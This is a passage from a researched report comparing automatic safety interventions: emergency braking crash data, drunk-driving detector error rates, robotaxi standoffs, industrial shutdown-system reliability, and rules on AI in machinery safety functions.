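NASA's method of compressing the terrain map only raises the mapped ground level, by about 15 feet in the California tests, so compression errors lead to early takeovers rather than crashes. A learned model that estimates distances from camera images would also lack this advantage, because it can overestimate distances as well as underestimate them.

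The test methods apply to other systems better than the results do. Developers of a learned monitor for cars or robots could measure how late users want it to act, then run it on recordings of ordinary use and count how often it would have blocked an action. The test on recordings would work less well for gun locks, because ordinary use would include so few shots in self-defence.

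## Road vehicles: crash records, unwanted braking and cars that refuse to start

Auto GCAS has prevented about a dozen crashes, too few for detailed statistics. Automatic emergency braking is far more common, and police reports cover hundreds of thousands of crashes involving cars with and without it. There is much less data on technology that prevents drunk people from driving and on driverless cars that stay put while someone stands in front of them.

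### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest recent study of injuries is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the independent non-profit that runs the analysis, matched these records to police crash reports from 16 states.

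The researchers did not know how far each car in the study had driven. They estimated its exposure to traffic from how often similar cars were hit from behind, on the assumption that a car's own automatic brakes make little difference to that. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, compares two ratios:

reduction = 1 − (*A*/*B*) / (*C*/*D*),

where *A* is the number of cars with automatic braking that ran into the vehicle ahead and *B* is the number that were hit from behind. *C* and *D* are the same counts for cars without it. If cars without automatic braking hit another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The study also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year.

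| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The reduction in injury crashes includes both crashes that automatic braking prevented and those it made mild enough that no one was injured. The effect on the worst crashes was smaller, possibly because they happen at higher speeds, when cars are harder to stop. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes was larger for newer cars, at 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

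These estimates could be too high if careful drivers are more likely to buy cars with automatic braking. Careful drivers run into other people less often but are probably hit from behind about as often as anyone else, so the method would count some crashes they avoided through care as prevented by the brakes. However, the effect did not shrink as makers fitted the brakes to nearly every new car, which suggests that careful buyers' choices explain little of it. The estimates could also be too low, because PARTS knew whether a car had the system but not whether the driver had switched it off.

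Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning, so the 49% is the combined effect of both. The lane-keeping results hint at how much warning and intervention might each contribute. Cars that only warned drivers about drifting out of their lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road, while cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer.

Automatic braking for pedestrians has had a much smaller effect, reducing frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. A pedestrian can step into the road within the car's stopping distance, and may be hard to see at night. PARTS estimated a 10% reduction in fatal and serious cases, but there were too few cases to be confident of any benefit.

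PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 front-to-rear crashes and found that cars with automatic braking made up an unexpectedly large share of those involving older drivers, curves or wintry roads. Ice lengthens the stopping distance, and a sensor facing straight ahead may detect the car in front late on a bend. But the study measured how common automatic braking was in each kind of crash, so it can't show how well the system worked in those conditions.

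### Whether false braking causes crashes

A car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. If automatic braking made this more common, it would cause harm and also distort the main result, because the method assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit. For example, if cars with automatic braking were hit 10% more often per mile driven, the true reduction in crashes where they hit someone else would be about 44% rather than 49%.

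PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used the actual mileage of 8.6 million vehicles to compare how often those with and without automatic braking were hit from behind. Vehicles with automatic braking were hit at the same rate or less often. This is good evidence that false braking does not cause many police-reported collisions across the fleet. But the study covered only small SUVs and pickup trucks, two models from each maker, and combined their results, so one badly tuned model could brake for no reason far too often without changing the average much.

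Regulators usually learn about unwanted braking from drivers' complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, many of them from drivers using driver-assistance features. The same month it opened one into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, and in 2024 it widened that investigation to nearly 3 million. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reported an investigation into about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia lorries, with 18 complaints of braking when there was no obstacle.

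That is one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas, one for every 6,100 Hondas and one for every 14,000 Freightliners. These numbers can't be used to rank the systems, because most drivers who experience false braking never report it and publicity prompts more reports. Measuring the rate of false blocks would require recordings of ordinary driving, similar to the replayed Cessna flights.

A 2021 Tesla recall shows that a learned component can cause false braking even when the scene is ordinary. After a software update, a communication fault between two chips made the neural networks that process video run less consistently, so they sometimes calculated the wrong speed for nearby vehicles. This could trigger the emergency brakes. Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars and corrected the software remotely within days. Remote updates made the quick repair possible, but an update had also brought the fault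 to all those cars.

Designers can reduce false braking by making a system wait longer or ignore doubtful detections, but this can also be dangerous, as a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 showed.

### Two tests for false braking

The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for false activation, described in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks. These plates can reflect radar strongly. In the other, the car drives at the same speed through a 4.5-metre gap between two parked dummy cars. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking, so milder unwanted braking is allowed. At 0.25 g, a car loses nearly 9 km/h every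 second.

These tests should catch an obvious defect, such as braking for steel plates or parked cars, but they can't establish how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary use. To show that false braking happens less than once in a million trips, engineers would need about three million trips without it. The tests are also run in daylight, on a dry road, with no bridges or signs overhead. Overhead metal is a known source of radar errors, so the tests omit one of the likelier causes of false braking.

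The standard also bars makers from giving drivers a control that turns the system off, although the system may shut down in some modes, such as towing or low-range four-wheel drive. Makers may fit an off switch in police-owned vehicles, presumably because officers sometimes have to drive at or into another car. This exemption grants permission in advance by type of owner, so the car doesn't have to judge whether a particular collision is justified. F-16 pilots, by contrast, can switch off ground-collision avoidance. The ban protects people outside the car by preventing drivers from turning the system off when its braking annoys them, but it also makes false braking harder to tolerate.

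### Higher speeds and a later deadline

Twenty carmakers had already pledged voluntarily in 2016 to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2, 2026) that all twenty had done so. The standard was low. A system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 mph to 15 mph before it hit the test target, and many current systems do far better.

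FMVSS 127 requires cars travelling at up to 80 km/h to stop on their own without hitting a stationary car. The limit rises to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver also brakes moderately a second after the warning. Cars must also avoid hitting pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

Unwanted braking is harder to avoid at higher speeds. To stop before hitting an obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) before it would otherwise hit it, where *a* is the deceleration its brakes can produce. With strong braking of 0.9 g, that is about 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to brake earlier, when an attentive driver is more likely to be about to steer round the obstacle.

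This lends some support to the industry's objections. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts how the carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. NHTSA largely refused that November, and the association's president said that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

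On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major makers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones to September 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. The extension is still a proposal, despite the title, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

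Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group pointed out that the 2024 rule had already given makers more than five years to comply, and that the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Harris and colleagues report that NHTSA estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. On that figure, a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths, minus any that makers prevent voluntarily. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much false braking the extra time would remove, and nobody has published a figure for that.

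### Detecting drunk drivers

A law that Congress passed in 2021 would have cars respond to the driver's condition, whereas automatic braking responds to the car's position. It requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that passively detects impairment, or a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, and then prevents or limits driving. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

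Engineers are pursuing two approaches to detecting impaired drivers. One measures alcohol directly, from the driver's breath in the cabin or by shining light into the skin of a finger, and compares the result with a limit, as conventional blocking systems do. The other infers impairment from eye movements, facial features and steering, usually with a camera. It relies heavily on trained models, and its designers have to distinguish drunkenness from tiredness, illness and the way some people normally look.

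NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for a rule. The agency found no system in production that can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. It also needs a test that gives every maker the same result. Because that is difficult with drunk people, its engineers have built a prototype device that imitates a drunk driver's breath.

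The report's main objection is accuracy. It cites about 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and about 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. Suppose that each episode is one trip, and that a detector is right 99.9% of the time about both sober and impaired drivers:

| | Trips | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million | 127,000 |
| Sober | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |

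If a detector were 99.9% accurate, only about 36% of its blocks would be right, because sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones. For half of its blocks to be right, it could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 1,800, and for 90% to be right, only one in 16,000. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9%.

The agency's own estimate is lower than the table's. It writes that 99.9% accuracy "could result in millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, but does not show the calculation. The inputs are also rough, because the trip count comes from a 2022 survey and the count of impaired episodes comes from 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people drove. Cars with the technology would also take many years to replace those without it.

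### Who gets blocked, and how often

A total of 227 million false blocks a year would average about one for each of America's roughly 235 million licensed drivers. Some drivers would probably get more than others, because a camera that misreads a person's drooping eyelid once is likely to misread it again. If 1% of drivers got half the false blocks, each of them would be stopped about once a week.

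A simple remedy is for the car to take a second reading after a positive one and refuse to start only if both are positive, but this works only if the errors are independent. In that case, false blocks would fall from 227 million a year to about 227,000, and more than 99% of the remaining blocks would be right. The number of impaired drivers who got through would only double, to about 254,000. But a second reading wouldn't help someone whose face or medical condition triggers the detector every time. To judge such a system, regulators therefore need to know how its errors are distributed among drivers as well as its overall accuracy.

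Errors probably also depend on how much the driver has drunk. A breath sensor should wrongly block a driver with no alcohol in their blood less often than one just under the limit, and NHTSA singles out accuracy around the limit as a weakness. Wrongly blocking a driver who has had three glasses of wine does less harm than blocking one who has had none. If most errors involved drivers who had been drinking, false blocks would do much less harm than the table implies. Measuring alcohol has this advantage over reading faces, because a camera has no baseline as clear as zero alcohol.

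### Whether the mandate would be worth its mistakes

Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all American road deaths. *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, a fact sheet by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that fitting every new car with drunk-driving prevention technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That figure assumes that all cars have the technology and that it works.

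Even a system whose blocks are mostly wrong could be worth having. At 99.9% accuracy, it would make about 22,700 false blocks for each of those 10,000 lives saved. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million, so the lives alone would justify the system if a false block cost the driver less than about $620 on average. A five-minute wait costs far less, though a false block that loses someone a job may cost far more.

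Some false blocks could also kill, for example by stopping a parent from driving a child to hospital or a woman from escaping a violent partner. If one false block in 22,700 led to a death, the system would cause as many deaths as it prevented. Few journeys are that urgent, so the true rate is probably much lower, but nobody has measured it. The people harmed would be sober, while many of those saved would be drunk drivers. Anyone who thinks stranding an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a guilty one will want a higher standard than this calculation sets.

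Under the law, cars may "prevent or limit" driving, so a maker could let a flagged driver continue at low speed, or allow one emergency journey after a call to an operator. Either option would make a false block less harmful, but drunk drivers could abuse both.

Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch" and have tried to cut off its funding. In November 2023, the House of Representatives rejected one such attempt by 229 votes to 201. The law does not require cars to let the police or anyone else stop them remotely. But a camera that monitors the driver's eyes produces data that insurers and prosecutors might want. MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share such data, and says MADD would reject any technology that gave the government access. These assurances are weaker than a ban on collecting the data, which Congress could add to the law.

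The campaign group MADD and the regulator, NHTSA, also disagree about whether the technology is ready. MADD states that it "already exists today", and lists suppliers who have announced products. One, Smart Eye, expects two Japanese car models to include its camera-based alcohol detection in 2028. MADD estimates that adding detection to an existing driver-monitoring camera would cost only a few dollars a car, and that the breath system would cost $150 to $200 at first. NHTSA says nobody has independently verified that any of these products is accurate enough. Both may be right, because a supplier can announce a product before anyone has verified its accuracy. Selling the cameras first as warning-only systems would let makers count false alarms among real drivers before any car refused to start.

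### The record of breath-test interlocks

Courts and licensing authorities already order people convicted of drink-driving to fit an ignition interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The device uses no machine learning. NHTSA considers interlocks proven for this group. A 2011 review of 15 studies by Elder and colleagues found that repeat arrests were typically about two thirds lower while the device was fitted. After it was removed, offenders were arrested about as often as those who had never had one.

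Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes in states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving than in states with weaker rules. Interlocks may not account for the whole difference, because states with strict interlock laws may differ in other ways, such as how actively the police enforce those laws.

Interlocks have two advantages that a detector in every car would lack. The driver cooperates by giving a proper breath sample, which is much easier to measure than air drifting around a cabin. And convicted drivers, who are the ones given interlocks, are much more likely to try to drive drunk. If, hypothetically, 2% of their attempts to start the car were over the limit, the 99.9% detector would be right in about 95% of its blocks, compared with 36% for the general public. A court has also decided that these drivers should bear the inconvenience.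 The success of interlocks is therefore good evidence that blocking the ignition prevents drunk driving, but it is little help in estimating how many sober people a universal system would stop.

Alcohol interlocks require further breath samples during a journey, but a failed sample generally doesn't cut the engine. The device records the failure and may set off the horn or lights until the driver stops. Stopping a car in its lane could cause a crash, a problem NHTSA also raises for passive systems. A system can keep a parked car from setting off, but to stop one safely on a motorway it would have to find somewhere to pull over, which requires much of the technology of a driverless car.

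### Driverless cars with someone in the way

A driverless car that stops to avoid hitting someone can leave its passenger in danger. In September 2024, a woman was riding alone in a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco when two men stepped in front of it and asked for her phone number. The car stayed stopped while they stood there. She filmed them, and the video spread widely. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or edged forward.

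This behaviour is easy to exploit. In 2023, protesters in the same city found they could immobilise driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The cars use trained models to recognise people and predict their movements. The Waymo correctly detected the men in front of it and did what its designers intended, so the men did not need to fool those models.

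Waymo has responded to such incidents with human support. Passengers can call an agent from inside the car, and the agent can talk to them and contact the police. Waymo's remote staff can also suggest a route to a stuck car, but the car's software decides whether to follow it. These measures help a frightened passenger, and the prospect of cameras and police may deter some people, but none of this gets the car away from someone determined to stand in front of it.

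There is no published rate for such incidents. Waymo, which was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week at the time, described them as very rare. Almost everyone who stands in front of a driverless car is crossing the road, waiting for a friend or playing a prank, which favours Waymo's cautious rule. A car that drove at people whenever it suspected a threat would mostly endanger harmless people. Even at walking pace, a two-tonne vehicle can knock someone down and run over them.

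But a passenger in a driverless car can't drive at an attacker, which the law may allow a driver with no other way out to do. The car's designers have decided in advance to put the safety of the person outside first, whatever that person is doing, and the passenger has no authority to override the car.

Giving passengers an override would create a different danger, because a passenger could falsely report a threat to drive into a crowd. Automatic braking that the driver couldn't cancel would help against such an attacker, and an emergency brake probably cut short the 2016 lorry attack in Berlin.

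A better compromise would be to let a remote agent decide when there is time. Emergency braking has about a second to act, but a standoff with someone in front of the car can last for minutes, which is long enough for an agent to look through the cameras, listen to the passenger and authorise a limited response. The agent could be allowed to choose only movements that take the car further from everyone outside, such as reversing or turning into an empty lane. The decision would then not depend on who was in the right, and a passenger could not use the car as a weapon by lying. Retreating also worked better than holding still in Cao and colleagues' simulated battery experiment.

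The car cannot retreat if people surround it. It can then either keep its doors locked until help arrives or push through the crowd, and waiting will usually be safer for everyone. Waiting would not be safer if the attackers had a gun or set the car on fire. The passenger might then do better to get out and run, so she must always be able to open the doors herself.

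## Industrial shutdown systems: failure rates, spurious trips and the rules on AI

A refinery or chemical plant can usually be made safe by shutting it down, whereas a robotaxi surrounded by strangers may have no safe move. Engineers can estimate in advance how often a plant's shutdown system will fail and how often it will trip for no reason. These systems follow fixed rules and normally contain no learned component. Machine learning has begun to appear in related safety equipment, such as cameras that detect people close to dangerous machines.

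### A controller that only shuts things down

An ordinary control system keeps a plant's pressures, temperatures and flows where the operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system monitors the same process and acts only when a reading crosses a limit. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides the safety system into sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers. The logic solver is often a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that also checks itself for faults.

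When the pressure in a tank rises to a first limit, an alarm alerts the operators. If it reaches a second limit, the safety PLC cuts the current to a small electric valve, and a spring then closes the main shutdown valve. A power failure would also release the spring. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It reduces missed harms but adds false blocks, because a blown fuse stops the plant even when the pressure is normal. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* therefore recommends that designers calculate the rate of unneeded shutdowns in advance.

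An offshore platform has a second, emergency shutdown system in case the pressure keeps rising. It can close more valves and stop the main generators. Staff can trigger it with a pushbutton, and confirmed gas or fire triggers it automatically. Each system needs its own sensors and controllers so that one fault can't disable both. The two systems sometimes share a shutdown valve, but each then has its own electric valve to operate the shared one.

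Shutting down is not always safe. Lundteigen notes that some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping early could make the reaction run out of control. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling system running after the reactor stops. Where no single fallback is safe in every situation, designers choose the one that suits the most critical operating mode.

### Safety integrity levels

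IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its version for the process industry. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if needed more than once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
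| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year on average, including most emergency shutdowns. Each level also has requirements for how engineers design and check the system, so a low calculated failure rate alone does not qualify a system for a high level.

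A higher safety integrity level (SIL) doesn't always make a plant safer. According to Lundteigen, SIL 4 equipment can be hard to maintain and may stop production more often. Process plants usually combine several protection layers at SIL 1 or 2, while railway signalling needs SIL 4 because no other system backs it up.

### The chance of failing on demand

The dangerous failures are the hidden ones, such as a pressure sensor stuck on a normal reading. Nobody notices until the next test, or until the pressure rises and the system doesn't shut the process down. If one sensor fails this way at a rate λ, the chance that it has already failed at time *t* after a test is about λ*t*. With a time *T* between tests, this chance rises steadily from zero to λ*T*, so its average is λ*T*/2.

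If a plant has two sensors and either can trigger the shutdown, both must fail before the plant loses its protection. The chance that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages λ²*T*²/3. If the plant has three sensors and two must agree to trigger the shutdown, it loses its protection when any two have failed. Three pairs could fail, so the average is three times as large, or λ²*T*².

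Sensors can also report danger when there is none, causing a false block, which plant engineers call a spurious trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives matching approximations for the rate of these trips. In the table, *s* is the rate of false readings from one sensor and *R* is the time needed to repair it. The figures cover only the sensors and assume that each kind of failure happens once in a million hours, tests are yearly, repairs take 24 hours and sensors fail independently.

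| Sensors that must report danger | Chance of failing on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no spare | λ*T*/2, or 1 in 230 | *s*, or once in 114 years |
| Either of two | λ²*T*²/3, or 1 in 39,000 | 2*s*, or once in 57 years |
| Both of two | λ*T*, or 1 in 114 | 2*s*²*R*, or once in 2.4 million years |
| Any two of three | λ²*T*², or 1 in 13,000 | 6*s*²*R*, or once in 790,000 years |

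Compared with a single sensor, two sensors that can each stop the plant alone make missed harms much rarer but double the spurious trips. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of a missed harm. Two-of-three voting, which stops the plant when any two of three sensors agree, keeps both missed harms and spurious trips low.

### Why two-of-three voting is common

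The figure of 790,000 years is not credible because sensors can fail together. Sensors of the same make can share a design fault, and one technician can calibrate all three wrongly. If 5% of failures affect every sensor at once, the chance of failing on demand rises to about 1 in 4,100 for either-of-two and 1 in 3,500 for two-of-three, so the two arrangements miss nearly the same number of dangers. But two-of-three trips spuriously only about once in 2,300 years, compared with once in 57 years for either-of-two.

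Those intervals are for one safety function. A plant with 500 such functions would have about four spurious trips a year with single sensors, about nine with either-of-two and about one every four or five years with two-of-three. The third sensor also lets technicians test one sensor at a time while the plant keeps running.

Better sensors can't make up for an unreliable valve, because the shutdown fails if any stage fails. If a single valve has the same failure rate as one sensor, it will fail about once in 230 demands, however many sensors there are. Ye's example therefore puts two shutdown valves in the same pipe, so that either can stop the flow in an emergency. The second valve also makes an accidental shutdown more likely, because either valve can close by mistake.

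IEC 61511 requires engineers to set a maximum spurious-trip rate for each safety function, whereas the aviation standard for safety filters only recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms. But IEC 61511 gives no formula for the spurious-trip rate, and Ye writes that engineers often ignore the requirement. Ye also found that a widely used American technical report gives the wrong formula for systems where two of four sensors must agree.

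### What an unneeded shutdown costs

The most obvious cost of a trip is lost production. A 1,000-megawatt nuclear reactor that is offline for two days loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $2.4 million at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour. A trip in a small unit with product in storage may cost very little.

Ye also lists two ways spurious trips can reduce safety. Staff have to investigate the trip and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. And operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, as pilots switch off warnings that annoy them.

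Regulators count shutdowns partly for safety reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks each reactor's unplanned scrams, or rapid shutdowns, and a reactor with more than three per 7,000 hours of operation falls out of the top performance band for that measure. The count includes scrams that were needed, so it does not measure how often reactors shut down unnecessarily.

Whether an extra sensor makes a plant safer depends partly on how dangerous restarts are. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in 20 years. At the independent failure rates in the table, a second sensor that can trip the plant alone prevents about one accident every 4,600 years, but causes one more spurious trip, and so one more restart, every 114 years. The sensor would do more harm than good only if more than one restart in 40 led to an equally bad accident. Few plants that dangerous to restart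 could stay open. But if sensors gave false readings 100 times as often, one bad restart in 4,000 would cancel the benefit.

### Permits, keys and maintenance modes

Maintenance raises a version of the consent problem. Reaching into a press or opening a vessel can be routine or fatal depending on whether the person has prepared for it, and a sensor at the machine can't detect that. Plants handle this by authorising the work in advance.

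For hazardous work, a supervisor issues a permit to work, a signed document that names the job, equipment, precautions and hours it covers. Someone then isolates the equipment from its power supply, and each worker puts a personal padlock on the isolating switch. Nobody can turn the power back on until the last worker has removed their lock.

For tests that must be done while the plant is running, a technician can turn a bypass key that makes the safety PLC ignore one sensor. A light in the control room shows that the bypass is active. Industrial robots have a teaching mode, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go of the switch or clenches it in panic.

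A machine can also suspend a guard briefly as part of its normal cycle, for instance to let a pallet through. Engineers call this muting, and it needs its own safety assessment because a fault could suspend the guard at the wrong time. A TÜV certificate for a radar guard lists a separate failure rate for muting of about one dangerous failure in 195 million hours.

Permits are effective only if the right people know about them. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the night shift started a pump whose pressure relief valve had been removed for maintenance under a separate permit. The public inquiry concluded that gas probably leaked from where the valve had been. The explosions and fires killed 167 people.

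### When a bypass stays on

A forgotten bypass can quickly outweigh the benefit of good equipment. The two-of-three sensors in the table fail about once in 13,000 demands. If someone bypasses the whole function for one hour a year, a given demand has a 1 in 8,760 chance of falling in that hour, which is higher than the risk from independent sensor failures. A bypass left on for a week adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of failure on demand, enough to turn a SIL 2 function into a SIL 1 function.

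Bypassing one of the three sensors is less serious, but the effect depends on how the safety PLC is programmed. If it still needs two votes to shut the plant down, both remaining sensors must work, and the chance of failure rises from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 114 during the bypass. If one vote is now enough, the plant stays well protected but trips more often.

These calculations assume that danger is equally likely at any time. It is probably more likely while protection is bypassed, because people use bypasses during repairs and restarts. In August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers, while staff were restarting a pesticide unit after a long outage. The US Chemical Safety Board found that staff had not followed the written start-up procedure and had bypassed safety devices meant to prevent the runaway reaction.

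Some bypasses never appear on a control-room screen. Factory robots often stand behind a fence with an electromagnetic lock on its gate, which should stop the robot when someone opens the gate. According to Technický týdeník's *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*, technicians at many plants unscrew one half of the lock and fix it permanently to the other half. The fence then appears locked while the machine runs with people inside. The article also describes a worker leaving the enclosure and locking the gate without noticing a colleague inside. It promotes a camera meant to replace such fences and gives no figures, but both problems show that a lock that checks only the gate cannot detect people behind the fence.

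### A camera certified to stop machines

The camera is NeuraSafe, from the Czech company Invanta. Brno Region describes the company's sensor as a neural network that analyses camera images in real time. The sensor monitors the space around a machine, which can slow down when someone enters an outer zone and stop when they enter an inner one. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta announced that the sensor had met SIL 1 and called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world.

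Technický týdeník reports that laser guards also stop production for passing carts and drops of water, while the camera's learned component can tell people from objects. But the camera can miss a person whom a laser guard would detect, because the guard reacts to anything that breaks its beam, while the camera has to recognise the person, who may be crouching, half hidden or carrying a large box.

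SIL 1, the lowest level, allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for a guard that people set off every day. If people enter the danger zone ten times a day, the camera could miss no more than about one entry in 42,000 to stay within that limit. Engineers would need about 125,000 entries without a miss to support that rate by testing alone, according to the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure.

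Invanta's announcement gives no miss rate, no rate of needless stops and no description of the tests. It also doesn't specify whether the certified level covers a working camera's failure to recognise someone, or only hardware and software faults. Buyers should ask, because a neural network can miss a person without any such fault.

Sensors that locate objects by radar or sound have reached higher safety integrity levels. TÜV certified the radar guard to SIL 2, and exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair as suitable for SIL 2. Such a sensor may be the better choice where carts and pallets rarely pass, because it doesn't have to recognise what has entered the zone.

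A safety system's task is harder when it must recognise who someone is. In the student paper *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) trained a neural network to decide from a camera image whether a person was allowed into a dangerous area. Its best accuracy was 97%, with a small set of people in a controlled setting. At ten approaches a day, that would mean a mistake about every three days. Some mistakes would only keep authorised staff out, which the students treat as a matter of convenience, but others would let an untrained person in. A badge reader could check the same permission without machine learning, though people can lend each other badges.

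### What current guidance lets AI do

Government guidance is strictest about language models. Nine security agencies from seven countries jointly wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), because they can produce plausible but false information. The guidance is advice to plant owners and is not legally binding.

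CISA and its partner agencies are more open to smaller predictive models, which some modern controllers already use to detect anomalies. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. They also warn that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment and may not meet the standards for safety certification. Plants need to protect both safety controllers and AI models from tampering by attackers.

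Keeping a human in the loop suits maintenance recommendations better than shutdowns that must happen in milliseconds. For fast decisions, it matters more whether the AI can add a shutdown or prevent one. If a plant keeps its conventional sensors and also lets a learned monitor trip the plant, the arrangement works like either-of-two voting. The AI can't cause the sensors to miss a danger, but every false alarm it raises becomes a spurious trip. One false alarm a month would cause more trips than all 500 single-sensor functions in the earlier example. If the AI could instead veto shutdowns it judged unnecessary, there would be fewer spurious trips, but one wrong judgement could block a shutdown the plant needed.

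International standards are slowly catching up with AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. NeuraSafe is an example of the first, and a rule-based filter on a laboratory robot is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

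Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses. The German standards body DIN lists the first part as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the series is finished, certifiers have to apply standards written for conventional electronics. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson found those standards a poor fit for software that learns from data.

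### Europe's new machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), permits machine-learning components in safety functions. It replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another, listed by Baker McKenzie (2025), covers machines with such systems built in.

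The phrase "self-evolving" is ambiguous. Many neural networks stop learning before they are sold, and a manufacturer could claim that such a network no longer evolves. That reading would exempt many of the products that most need an outside check, because a network's errors are hard to predict even after it stops learning.

Under a second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, machinery makers will no longer have to apply the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. AI in other regulated products, such as lifts, has the same deadline under the AI Act.

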